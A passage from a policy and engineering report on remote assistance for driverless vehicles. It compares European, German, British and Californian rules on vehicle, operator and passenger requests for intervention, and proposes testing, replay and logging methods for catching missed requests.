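The Act and the EU regulation treat passengers differently. Under the Act, the supervisor must contact the people inside immediately once the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition. This helps a rider who is asleep, ill or unable to find the button, because the company has to initiate contact. The duty does not cover a moving car that is heading the wrong way, so the rider still has to call in that case.

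### Staffing, restarting and trials in Germany

The transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), was amended in May 2026. It requires a technical supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, the manufacturer's training, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The supervisor may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

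These requirements make a large staff expensive, but a company with too few people could lose its permission to operate in an area. Under the ordinance, the authority must withdraw that permission if the vehicle's keeper can no longer guarantee that someone can deactivate a vehicle or approve its manoeuvres during operation. The ordinance sets no maximum waiting time, but a control centre with a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco power outage could struggle to show that it met this condition.

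Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. These records would show a company how often its vehicles stop without good reason.

The drawback of investigating first is the time it takes. San Francisco had almost 1,600 Waymo stoppages during the outage. If each had needed a five-minute investigation, the staff would have needed about 133 hours of work before the last car could move. An exception in the ordinance would help. When a stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, the keeper's staff must remove it from the road at once and investigate afterwards from the stored data.

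Under the German rule, a vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals may leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates this. The EU regulation would accept the vehicle's own checks. The German rule adds a delay, but it prevents a vehicle that has assessed its situation incorrectly from restarting based on the same error.

During trials, but not in regular service, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the keeper to show that a reliable technical supervisor, present on the spot, monitors the vehicle permanently. This supervisor is therefore responsible for catching missed requests. That job ends when regular service begins, and the case for ending it depends on how few requests were missed during the trial.

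### Remote driving in Germany

Germany has also allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, under rules limited to five years, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, an article by the law firm CMS.

Under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), the remote person is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as they control it or have to control it. Because the definition includes the duty to control the vehicle, someone who looks away or lets go of the wheel is still the driver. Remote drivers have to notice hazards themselves and cannot wait for the vehicle to prompt them. Either the remote driver or the vehicle may trigger the minimal risk condition.

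Remote drivers must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper and have held a suitable licence for three years. Both they and their equipment must be in Germany. Their training covers taking over and handing back control, the effects of connection delay, and talking to passengers and the police.

The ordinance leaves the existing rules on autonomous vehicles in force. A company that combines an ADS with remote driving has to decide when responsibility passes between the ADS and the remote driver. Suppose an ADS requests a remote driver at 50 km/h and the driver accepts eight seconds later, after the car has travelled about 110 metres. The definition does not settle whether the person already "had to" drive during those eight seconds. The company should write its own rule, for example that the ADS keeps the driving task until the remote driver confirms the takeover, and the vehicle should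 record when that happens.

### The new UN regulation and Britain's Act

Approval rules may soon become more alike across countries. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN forum that harmonises them adopted UN Regulation No 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June 2026. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. UN regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so this one will probably apply from early 2027, and only in countries that adopt it. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement. A manufacturer designing a vehicle now should check the vehicle's requests and fallback manoeuvres against both No 185 and the EU's own regulation.

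Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making somebody answerable for missed requests. When nobody aboard a vehicle is legally in charge of it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act gives that operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

This responsibility does not depend on a signal from the vehicle. A company that failed to notice a car driving into roadworks could not easily defend itself by saying that the car sent no request for help. The Act also does not require a person to watch continuously. Regulations under the Act will determine what counts as adequate detection, and they might allow software alerts, human monitoring or both.

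Britain is also introducing its rules in stages. In 2025 the government planned to allow small pilot passenger services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026, and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### California and calls from emergency crews

California has focused on people outside the vehicle. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required manufacturers of driverless vehicles to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and to fit vehicles with a two-way voice device that lets nearby crews speak to a remote operator. If the telephone line is busy, a firefighter facing a car that blocks the street can use the device instead.

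Officials can also send the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Police or firefighters can therefore start an intervention across a whole fleet even if no vehicle, operator or passenger has detected a problem.

It would work well for a flood or a large fire but would be too slow for a traffic break on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

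For passengers, the main source is the Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for driverless vehicles, which first took effect in 2018. They required a communication link that reported the vehicle's location and status. If there was a remote operator, the link had to let passengers speak to that person when a failure endangered anyone. In April 2025, the department proposed rewriting its rules, so a company should check the latest text before relying on this wording.

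### Where the rules leave missed requests

EU and German law deal with missed requests mainly by treating poor recognition as a vehicle defect. The European Commission counts missed detection among the hazards manufacturers must control. The German ordinance requires vehicles to recognise roadworks, temporary lanes and police signals. If Waymo's freeway incidents had happened in Germany, the cars would probably have breached that requirement even if they had asked for help.

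This gives manufacturers a strong reason to improve detection, but it takes effect before approval or after an incident. Neither the EU regulation nor the German Act requires anyone to be watching while a car approaches the cones. Britain's Act may require it once its regulations are complete. California's geofencing message could prevent some incidents, but only if an official already knows about the danger.

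The required records have the same weakness. An EU-approved vehicle must log emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions as well as requests, so an investigator could search for emergencies that no request preceded and treat each as a case where the vehicle may have failed to request intervention. But a car that drove through a closed lane without an emergency manoeuvre or collision might leave no entry. The evidence would then have to come from road workers, passengers, video or the police.

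Regulators could narrow this gap at little cost by requiring companies to record every intervention that an operator began without being asked, and every call about a vehicle's driving. If the vehicle had sent nothing beforehand, the operator or caller may have noticed a problem for which the vehicle should have requested help.

| Rules | Must the vehicle ask? | May or must the operator act unasked? | What can passengers start? | What happens meanwhile? |
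| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | It must warn the operator, if there is one, at an ODD limit and after a major failure | May reroute or order a stop; no duty to watch | A call, if there is an operator; a stop in every case | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
| France | EU rules | May, if authorised and licensed; the definition sets no duty | EU rules | The ADS keeps the driving task |
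| Germany, technical supervisor | It must propose manoeuvres and report faults | May stop the vehicle; must act on status signals | The supervisor must contact them after a stop | Minimal risk condition until the supervisor has investigated |
| Germany, remote driving | Not defined | Must, as the legal driver | Not defined | The vehicle or the driver can trigger a minimal risk condition |
| Britain, not yet fully in force | Left to regulations | Has general responsibility for detecting problems | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
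| California | It must report location and status (2018 rules) | Must redirect the fleet within two minutes of an official message | A conversation after a dangerous failure, if there is an operator (2018 rules) | Minimal risk condition after a failure (2018 rules) |

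## Combining the three initiators and testing the result

Most laws don't make anyone responsible for catching a missed request, so a company has to arrange this itself. A sensible first step is to give each initiator the work the other two do badly. The vehicle should request help with anything its own detectors can find, because nobody else can react within a second. Operators should act on information from beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors, such as a closure report or trouble with another car. Passengers should report what happens in the cabin, and can offer a second opinion on the driving.

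All these reports should go to the control centre, which can open one case for each event and assign it to one named operator. The operator keeps the case until the vehicle is driving normally again or a field crew has taken over, so that reports don't get lost between teams. The operator also has to settle disagreements, and needs written rules for this because there is no time to debate while a car is moving.

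### When the parties disagree

If a passenger presses the stop button on a long bridge with no hard shoulder, the passenger should decide whether the vehicle stops, and the ADS should decide where, because the passenger cannot see what is coming up behind. The vehicle should confirm the request at once and give a time, such as "stopping after the bridge, in about 40 seconds", because a passenger who hears nothing may try to open a door.

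This rule fails if the ADS never finds a place to stop that it accepts, so an operator should join automatically if the vehicle has not stopped within a minute. It also fails if the cabin is on fire, because stopping in the lane may then be less dangerous than driving on. An operator who can see the cabin should be able to order that stop. If no operator answers within a few seconds, a smoke sensor in the cabin could confirm the passenger's report.

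The opposite conflict arises when an operator orders a move and the ADS rejects it. The companies that wrote to Senator Markey generally let the ADS prevail. According to its letter, May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Waymo tests every software release to check that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on Markey's findings from his office, casts doubt on these assurances because a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after acting on a wrong answer.

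A better rule depends on why the ADS rejects the operator's instruction. If the ADS detects something in the path, its decision should prevail, because its sensors are at the scene and the operator's video is slightly delayed. If the instruction conflicts only with a traffic rule or an ODD limit, the operator may authorise an exception at low speed where the law allows. If the operator orders a stop, the ADS may choose how to stop but should not override the order.

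The first part of this rule can strand a vehicle in front of a harmless cloud of steam. After two rejections, the operator should try something else, such as a different route or a field crew. An operator who keeps redrawing the same path may eventually find a version that the safety check wrongly accepts.

Tesla's operators have a stronger override, but the vehicle can still block it. They can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and only after the system checks the connection and the vehicle's health. These restrictions limit the harm from a bad order, but they may also block remote help for a vehicle with a serious fault, and someone then has to reach it in person. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get in and move it, according to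 *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* (Office of Senator Dave Cortese).

Two parties may also report the same event, for example when a passenger calls about a bump just as the vehicle sends a collision alert. The control centre should merge the reports into one case, record the time of each, and act on the more serious one until the operator has checked. This matters most after a crash. Waymo's vehicles are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent confirms it. If a passenger reports that someone is under the car, the car should stay still, because a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

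Merging requests can hide a second problem. A passenger with chest pain in a car stuck at roadworks needs an ambulance as well as a path round the cones, so the operator should be able to split a merged case.

A second report also makes a serious problem more likely. In the earlier example of passengers' calls about driving, only 12 of 812 calls, or 1.5%, concerned a serious problem. If the vehicle also sends its own request during a quarter of the serious calls and 1% of the others, three serious calls and eight harmless ones will have a matching request. The chance of a serious problem among those 11 calls is 27%, so they should go to the front of the queue.

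### One road closure, noticed three ways

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 mph, about 18 metres a second, towards a street that a water company has closed. The map does not show the closure. A row of cones, with a gap wide enough for a car, marks where the closure begins. The times below are invented.

In the first version, the vehicle recognises the cones from 150 metres away and sends a request one second later. Gentle braking takes about 80 metres, so the vehicle can drive on for three seconds before it has to slow down. An answer that takes ten seconds arrives just before the vehicle comes to a stop.

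In the second case, an operator reads a traffic report when the car is two minutes away, and takes 20 seconds to find the car on the map and change its route. In the third case, neither the car nor the operator has detected anything, and the car drives through the gap. The passenger takes 30 seconds to decide that something is wrong, reach an operator and explain.

| | Vehicle notices first | Operator notices first | Passenger notices first |
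| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from noticing to request or order | 1 second | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Distance travelled in that time | 18 metres | 360 metres | 540 metres |
| Where the car is by then | 130 metres before the cones | 1,790 metres before the cones | 540 metres past the cones, if it has not slowed |
| What the operator knows at the start | The vehicle's question and live video | The reported location, but not the scene | A spoken description, and that the vehicle has not asked for help |
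| Likely error | Approving a path through the gap | Acting on an old report, or closing the wrong street | Dismissing the call, or stopping the car beside a trench |

The vehicle reacts fastest, but the operator has by far the most room to act because the report arrived early. Without it, an operator scanning ten cars would notice the problem, on average, about 12 seconds after it began, when the taxi was already 210 metres inside the closure.

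The operator's first step should differ in each version. When the vehicle sends a question, the operator should look at the whole scene before answering. An operator acting on a report can reroute the car first and check the report afterwards. When a passenger calls, the operator should slow the car, if the system allows it, while finding out what lies ahead.

Unlike the other two versions, the passenger's call also suggests that the ADS has mistaken a closed road for an open one, so the operator should not rely on the car's status data and should keep other cars off the street.

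### How much three layers catch

In the detector example, vehicles missed five requests per million miles. Suppose operators catch 20% of these, which leaves four, and passengers catch 40% of what remains. The number left is

5 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4) = 2.4 per million miles.

This is correct if the 40% covers only the cases that operators missed. A company is more likely to have measured it on all missed requests. Using that figure here assumes independence, meaning that passengers are just as good at catching the cases operators miss as the ones operators catch.

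The overlap between the two groups shows how much this matters. Out of 100 missed requests, operators notice 20 and passengers notice 40:

| Cases that both notice | Noticed by at least one | Noticed by nobody | Left per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 8 (independent) | 52 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the operators add nothing, because passengers notice every case the operators do. This could happen if both groups notice only obvious trouble, such as a car circling a block.

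The assumption also fails for empty cars, where no passenger can request help. If half the missed requests occur in empty cars, so do two of the four that operators fail to catch. Passengers catch 40% of the other two, or 0.8, which leaves 3.2 missed. The company should therefore calculate the rate separately for occupied and empty cars, and perhaps have operators pay more attention to empty ones.

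A single condition can make all the layers fail at once. An operator usually sees the road through the vehicle's own cameras, so low sun that hides a barrier from the ADS may also hide it from the operator and dazzle the passenger. Adding operators who watch the same video would help little, so at least one layer should use evidence from outside the vehicle, such as a list of road closures.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate how many cases nobody noticed. Ecologists count fish this way, by checking how many appear in both of two catches. If operators report 20 cases, passengers report 40 and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 40 / 8 = 100. But if both groups notice the same easy cases, the overlap might be 16. The estimate would then fall to 50, with only six cases unnoticed, although the true total could still be 100, with 56 unnoticed. Because this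 kind of overlap lowers the estimate, the result is best treated as a minimum.

### Asking local staff what goes wrong

Crash records are a poor source of test scenarios because they leave out trouble that somebody prevented. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the National Exhibition Centre (NEC) in Birmingham, England, where a project is deploying a Level 4 shuttle bus. Risks that local staff recognise and deal with don't appear in the crash data, but a driverless vehicle would still face them.

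The researchers therefore interviewed 13 local safety experts from traffic safety, bus driving, event management, and safety and marshalling. Each had three to nine years of relevant experience. In two group sessions of about an hour, the experts wrote awkward events on sticky notes and placed them on a map of the shuttle's route. The interviews produced 105 scenarios.

Some involve animals, such as a stag jumping a fence and running onto the road. Others involve objects, such as rolls of carpet left on the roadway, and others involve road users, such as a forklift driving on the wrong side. The fourth group, which the researchers call local control, was new to them. The venue's own control centre changes road layouts, reverses traffic and closes routes, and it may suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport.

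Medojevic and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by what makes them hard for a vehicle:

| Difficulty for the vehicle | Scenarios |
| --- | --- |
| One of perception, manoeuvring or decision-making | 18 |
| Perception and manoeuvring | 42 |
| Perception and decision-making | 15 |
| Manoeuvring and decision-making | 2 |
| All three | 28 |

In all, 87 of the 105 scenarios combine at least two difficulties. The count does not measure danger, since a single failure to perceive a pedestrian can be worse than a complicated traffic jam. The study is limited to one unusual venue, and each expert took part in only one session. The researchers did not check whether further interviews would keep producing new scenarios, or test whether an operator could solve the problems.

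The local control scenarios are the most useful for testing who initiates an intervention, because the venue's staff know about a traffic change before the vehicle, the operator or the passenger does. At busy times, marshals send traffic through car parks to make room for a longer queue. A shuttle might treat the marshal as a pedestrian and continue along its usual road. The venue has no direct way to tell the vehicle, so a test should also check whether a marshal can reach the operator in time.

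Other catalogues draw on people who work with remote operation. According to Medojevic and colleagues, *A Helping Human Hand* (Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues, 2022) compiled 74 cases from control-centre observations, interviews and trials. Tener and Lanir (2024) interviewed 14 teleoperation experts for *Investigating intervention road scenarios for teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*. A company could start with these lists and then interview the road workers, bus drivers and police officers who know its routes.

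### Making each initiator fail

The French Ministry for Transportation says a system that relies on remote intervention to operate safely must include that intervention in its safety demonstration. A test in which all three initiators work is not enough for this. Testers should run each scenario once with each initiator working alone and once with none working. For 105 scenarios, that makes 420 runs, which is practical in simulation but probably not on a test track.

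Testers can make the vehicle fail by feeding its software a false reading, such as an open lane where the road is closed. They can make the passenger fail by leaving the car empty, or by putting someone in it who is asleep, too young to use the controls or unable to speak the operator's language. Testers should then check whether anyone else notices, and how far the car has travelled by then.

A request may reach an empty desk, or an operator may accept it and then fall ill. A whole centre may also empty at once, and Zoox gives the example of a fire drill in its letter to the senator. Testers should try all three situations with simulated vehicles, without warning the staff, and measure how long another person or centre takes to pick up the case.

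Tests should make the connection fail before the vehicle has sent its request, while it is waiting for an answer, and while it is following advice outside its ODD. The last case is the most dangerous, as in Brettin and colleagues' construction-site example.

Tests should slow the link as well as cut it, because a vehicle can detect a lost link more easily than a slow one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports a typical one-way delay of 100–140 milliseconds for May Mobility but a worst case of 500, and a worst case of 333 for Zoox. Motional's data take 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the agent's reply takes 80. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, and the office found no research or federal standard establishing how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Testers should therefore increase the delay in steps until the vehicle stops accepting answers, and freeze the video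 to check that the operator's screen shows how old the picture is.

### Replaying trips to find missed requests

Companies already replay recorded events, but mostly to train people. According to their letters, Waymo uses playback in its simulation training, and May Mobility recreates sessions that an agent could have handled better. Tesla audits a random sample of help requests. These reviews start from occasions when a vehicle and a person were already in contact, so they will seldom reveal cases where a vehicle should have asked for help but did not.

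To find missed requests, reviewers have to study trips on which nothing seemed to happen. They can run the recordings through a more sensitive detector, or ask people to watch the video and mark where they would have wanted help, without telling them what the vehicle did. A random search would find about one missed request per 10,000 hours of driving, at a rate of five per million miles and an average speed of 20 mph.

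A targeted search takes far less work. Reviewers could begin with trips that passed a reported closure, ended in a passenger complaint, or took a different path from other cars on the same street. But they also need a random sample, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of trouble somebody thought to look for.

The random sample has to be large to support a claim about safety. By a common statistical rule of thumb, finding no events in *n* million miles shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 / *n* per million miles. To show that fewer than 2.4 requests go missing per million miles, reviewers would have to check 1.25 million miles, find no missing requests, and be sure they had not overlooked any.

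Replay also cannot show the barrier if the cameras never captured it. If the new software would have turned left where the old version went straight, the recording does not show what would have happened next, so the testers need a simulation. Replay is possible only if the company keeps the data. May Mobility does not retain the raw stream it sends to its agents after a session ends, although it keeps vehicle logs and records its agents' screens.

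### What to record

EU rules require a log of requests to and from the operator but not of passengers' calls, so a company that wants to compare initiators needs to log those calls too.

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiator | Who noticed first, and everyone who reported the event later | The case may name whoever got through first |
| Missed requests | Cases found by operators, passengers, outsiders or replay, per million miles | More searching finds more cases |
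| Unneeded requests | Requests that the vehicle could have done without | A wrong answer can make a needed request look unneeded |
| Time to request | From the first visible sign of trouble to the request | The clock may start only when a detector fires |
| Time to answer | From the request to a usable reply, including the slowest 1% | An average hides long waits |
| Outcome | Whether the vehicle continued, stopped, crashed or needed a crew, by initiator | Passengers may report harder cases than vehicles do |

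Unneeded requests are the hardest of these to count. Bogg and Birrell could count unneeded interventions in their experiment because they had decided beforehand which halts were harmless. On the road, nobody knows for certain what the vehicle would have done without help. Replaying a sample of requests in simulation, with the operator's answer removed, would give a reasonable estimate of how many were unneeded.

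The timing measures depend on when recording begins. Interiano wrote that Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the assistance tool. That recording alone would omit the time the truck waited for a specialist to open the tool. The response timer should start when the vehicle sends its request, and the log should include requests that nobody opened.

### The number that seven companies withheld

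Senator Markey asked each company how many remote assistance sessions it had per mile or per trip, and what share of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven told him. Their reasons differed:

| Company | Reason for not giving the frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Aurora | It varies, and the company is confident in its procedures; it offered a private briefing on sensitive details |
| May Mobility | It changes quickly, companies do not measure it in the same way, and it is confidential |
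| Motional | None stated |
| Nuro | Details could create security risks, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | The questions it left unanswered would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | It is a trade secret, and the raw number says little about performance |
| Zoox | None stated |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that the companies were hiding how autonomous their vehicles are, and said that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the figure to understand the risks. It was especially critical of Tesla, whose operators can drive a vehicle directly.

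May Mobility has a point about comparisons, since one company's count may include checks for a dirty seat and another's may not. Companies should therefore agree on a definition, such as the number of requests whose answers changed the vehicle's path per million miles, and publish their counts.

Waymo's two arguments seem to conflict. It wrote that the raw number is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", but also that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. Both could be true if the detailed data would reveal that progress but the total would not, in which case Waymo could publish the total.

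The senator's objection also has a weakness, because a high frequency of requests may mean that the software is poor or that it is sensibly cautious. If regulators published only this number, companies would have a reason to make their vehicles request help less often, and missed requests would rise. The frequency is useful only alongside the number of missed requests and what happened in each case.

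Markey responded to the findings by asking NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported. He also said he was working on a bill to regulate remote operators. On 29 January 2026, before he wrote to the companies, he had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). These reports would reveal some failed interventions, but probably not requests that an operator answered before the vehicle stopped.

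ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that in July Representative Kevin Mullin introduced another federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency crews.

California went further when its Department of Motor Vehicles finished rewriting its rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies no longer file disengagement reports, which recorded when the driving software switched off or a test driver took over. They instead report system failures, hard braking during testing, and "immobilizations".

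An immobilisation is a stop in a live traffic lane after which the vehicle cannot continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report must state how long the vehicle stood there, what people tried before they moved it manually, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. These details will show where remote assistance failed. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away on an agent's advice does not seem to meet the definition.

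The state also passed SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. They must immediately tell local authorities about a fleetwide failure that may create a hazard. They must also send the department quarterly data on how quickly their local technicians respond and how they handle immobilisations and emergencies, and the department will publish summaries. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the fine as up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

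Communications capacity does not guarantee that a person will answer. An earlier version of the bill addressed this more directly. The California Legislature described it as requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. The summary of the enacted law mentions no such ratio, and no duty to report how often vehicles request help or how often they should have done so but did not.
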